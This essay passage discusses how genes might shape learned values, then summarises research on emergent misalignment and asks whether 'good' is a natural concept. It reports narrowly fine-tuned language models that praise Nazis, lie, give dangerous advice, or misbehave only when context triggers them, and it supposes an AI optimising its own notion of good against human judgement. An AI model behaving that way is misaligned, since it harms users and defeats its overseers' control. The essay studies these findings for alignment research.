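Turner compares genes to engineers who want an AI to value trees. Before training, the engineers don't know which parts of the network will represent trees, so they can't write a program in advance that finds the concept and rewards it. He thinks the human cortex also starts out largely random. If so, genes cannot build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes the person afraid. They can build a circuit that connects to the eyes, because the cells that carry signals out of the retina are in predictable places. Such a circuit could crudely detect cute faces and trigger reward.

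Shared circuits would undermine this argument if they made the location of concepts predictable. Edge detectors might form in one area, shape detectors in the next, and the concept of a person at a reliable distance from both. Turner considers this possibility and replies that people born blind develop dramatically different functional areas. A circuit that relied on the usual location of the "person" concept would fail in people born blind, yet they care about others.

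That reply is too strong, because van den Hurk and colleagues and Mattioni and colleagues found similar category responses in blind and sighted people. But those studies found a loose resemblance across a whole region, which is much less precise than the location of a single concept. Turner's conclusion still looks plausible for a concept such as "death", though his evidence from blindness supports it less than he thought. He is very confident in it, and in his last revision he put the probability that genes directly access several interesting mental events at 3%.

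In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Steve Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, describes how the connection could form without a known location. He divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, which includes the cortex and amygdala, and a part whose circuits are specified by genes, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. In the genetically specified part, a simple detector responds to skittering movement and triggers alarm. In the learning part, a group of neurons receives a wide range of signals from the cortex and learns to predict the alarm.

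These neurons don't need the signal for "spider" to be labeled. Suppose that signal is active whenever the detector fires, the alarm has a strength of 1, and each encounter closes half the gap between the alarm and the prediction. Over three encounters, the prediction rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The prediction can itself trigger alarm, so the person now reacts when told there is a spider behind them, even though the detector hasn't fired.

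This learning could go wrong if the person is thinking about something else when the spider appears. In Byrnes's example, someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift might come to fear her. Byrnes proposes that the detector also forces attention onto the spider, and that these neurons learn only while attention is on what the eyes see.

Byrnes extends the idea to social feelings. Inborn detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking would signal the presence of another person, and learning would extend that signal to thoughts about people who are absent. When this signal turns on, attention to one's own bodily feelings would briefly stop. Any feeling the cortex represents at that moment would count as the other person's, and inborn circuits could respond to it with compassion or spite. Byrnes is very confident about the detectors and the learned predictions, fairly confident about the role of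 attention, and calls his accounts of particular social instincts speculative.

Young birds provide some support for the general scheme. A comment on Turner's post notes that a chick becomes attached to something large that moves nearby, which is nearly always a parent but can be a human or a glider. The chicks that were as attracted to a cat's movements as to a hen's made a similar mistake. We should expect such errors if a crude detector starts the process and learning finishes it, but not if a circuit locates the concept of a mother.

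Turner accepts that genes can guide learning through the senses in this way, so he and Byrnes disagree less than their titles suggest. He doubts that it works for concepts with no obvious sensory sign. A parent is large and moves, for example, but cheating can look exactly like honest trade. A critic replied that the body supplies other signs. On this view, animals had circuits for regulating hunger and fear long before they had a cortex, and the cortex may have linked its concepts to those circuits by learning to predict them. Turner answered that he knew of no evidence that would justify being confident this works for abstract concepts.

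Byrnes's account is easier to test, at least in principle. According to a comment on his article, the link between thinking "she feels pain" and feeling distress should need regular correction from real faces. Someone who saw no faces for months, even in photographs, might therefore lose some of that response. Isolating people to test this would be unethical, and the results would be hard to interpret because isolation affects people in many other ways.

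Some values may not need an inborn detector. The comment about imprinting also suggests that fear of death follows from learning to value the ability to act, since death removes that ability completely. If so, fear of death would be common among capable learners with very different rewards. This kind of learning is a much less promising explanation of kindness, because helping a stranger often reduces what the helper can do.

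On either account, what an animal comes to care about depends on its inborn signals and on what it encounters while learning. For example, one chick can learn to follow a hen while another with the same circuits learns to follow a glider. If an AI had the human concept of a person, but had neither the detectors nor a training process that served the same function, it would have no reason to respond to a person's pain as people do.

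### What narrow fine-tuning changes

Researchers can use language models to test how moral concepts are connected. In 2025, Betley and colleagues took models that normally behaved well and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on a small set of examples in which the model wrote insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the examples. When Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, the broad misbehaviour did not appear.

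The effect, known as emergent misalignment, suggests that the model represents careless code, lying and praise for Nazis as having something in common. Otherwise it is hard to see why training on one would produce the others. The security-class result also suggests that the shared feature is closer to harming the user than to writing a certain kind of code.

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues looked for this common element inside the models. They averaged a model's internal activity during harmful answers, subtracted the average during acceptable ones, and treated the difference as a direction. Models fine-tuned on different harmful material had similar directions. The cosine between them was mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. Removing the direction found in one model reduced bad behaviour in another.

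Models fine-tuned on different kinds of harmful advice may also rely on similar components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned one small model separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one word to another, by how much each contributed to the harmful direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. If each top five were chosen at random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would be less than 1 in 1,000.

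Replacing the contributions of each version's top five heads with those from the original model reduced harmful answers from 39% to 23% for medicine, 51% to 13% for finance and 42% to 11% for sport. Replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layers had much less effect. But the final test used only nine questions. All three versions also started from the same model, so it isn't surprising that training changed some of the same parts. Models trained from different random starting weights would be a better test of convergence.

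The three kinds of bad advice are also much alike, and the agreement weakens when the material is more varied. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared harmful directions within two larger models, Olmo and Qwen, after fine-tuning on different sets of examples:

| Model | Examples compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
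| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The unpopular tastes included a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which is odd but harmless. Yet the direction for bad medical advice was closer to the direction for these tastes than to the direction for the same advice written as code. Whether the examples looked like conversation seems to have mattered more than whether they were harmful.

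Li and colleagues also removed the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, and the model behaved worse. Removing the bad-medical-advice direction made it behave better. If both kinds of training had pushed the model along a single line from good to evil, removing either direction should have helped.

Their explanation is that bad behaviour spreads to questions that resemble the training examples. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's representation of each test question was from the average training example. Questions that were farther away got less harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and examples. They report the layer with the strongest correlation in each case, which makes the relationship look stronger, but it held across many layers.

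A different explanation is that fine-tuning gives a model a bad character. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), training on examples of an evil character produced stronger and more consistent misbehaviour than training on incorrect advice, and damaged the model's general abilities less. Li and colleagues object that when a prompt instructs a model to be evil, the harm doesn't decrease with distance from any training data. That is good evidence that fine-tuning differs from role-playing on instruction, but fine-tuning could still teach a character that appears mainly in settings similar to its training data. *Conditional misalignment* reports that common remedies, such as mixing harmless examples into the training, can leave a model that misbehaves only when something in the context triggers it.

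So even one model may have no single direction for good and bad. It could still have a broad concept of badness, because a direction is only one way to represent a concept. The model might represent harm in code and harm in conversation along different directions and connect them at a later stage. Betley's result remains the best evidence for such a connection.

Human text can explain the connection, because in stories, news reports and court records, people who deceive one victim often harm others, and writers condemn both kinds of behaviour in the same words. Grouping these behaviours together would help a model predict such text. The models had also been trained as helpful assistants before the fine-tuning. The harmful directions may partly capture the difference between that trained manner and its opposite, which would explain why an odd taste in music looks so much like bad medical advice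 in these comparisons.

### Whether "good" is natural

Some moral concepts seem useful to any creature that depends on others. Anyone who trades has to predict who will keep a bargain, and a group that punishes cheats can sustain cooperation that would otherwise collapse. Concepts like "cheat" and "fair share" would be useful because of how bargaining works, so aliens might develop similar ones independently.

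But "good" covers much more than keeping bargains. Evolutionary psychologists trace human moral instincts to life in large groups of intelligent primates who were mostly not closely related. An intelligent species that lived like ants, in colonies of sterile sisters, might treat the sacrifice of a thousand workers as routine. On this view, which applies the convergent abstraction hypothesis to "good", human cultures agree about what is good because they share a social history, and language models agree with them because they learn from what those cultures wrote.

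Defenders of a natural concept can reply that the ant example is about motives. People understand complete selfishness and complete altruism, though they are neither completely selfish nor completely altruistic. An intelligent ant could understand fairness between strangers, and use the concept to predict human behavior, without wanting to act on it. Different instincts are therefore weak evidence against a shared concept.

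This reply is right about simple concepts but less convincing about "good" as a whole. People who care about doing right keep refining their idea of what that means through hard cases and arguments, while someone who only wanted to predict them might need only a rough version. Even people who care disagree about how a concept such as freedom applies to a particular case, which makes it harder to say which version other minds would have to share.

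Fine-tuned models offer a little evidence that a model can keep the human concept of good while behaving badly. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compared how models rated themselves on several dimensions, including good versus evil. The average rating, where higher means worse, rose from 0.02 in the original models to 0.56 in the misaligned ones, then fell to 0.10 after further training corrected their behaviour. If the misalignment training had changed what "good" meant to the models, they might have behaved badly and still rated themselves as good. They mostly seem to have kept the human meaning and rated themselves as worse by that standard. The ratings could also be part of the learned behaviour, since villains in fiction often say that they are villains.

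The difference between a natural concept and a merely convergent one matters most when an AI pursues "good" with great skill. Searching for the best possible outcome by its own concept of good would be much like an attacker's search for pictures that fool a classifier, and the AI could settle on an outcome that scores highly by its concept but badly by ours. If "good" is natural, further learning should tend to correct such mismatches. If the AI has only matched how people talk about ordinary cases, that match would not stop the search from finding an unusual case where the two concepts differ.
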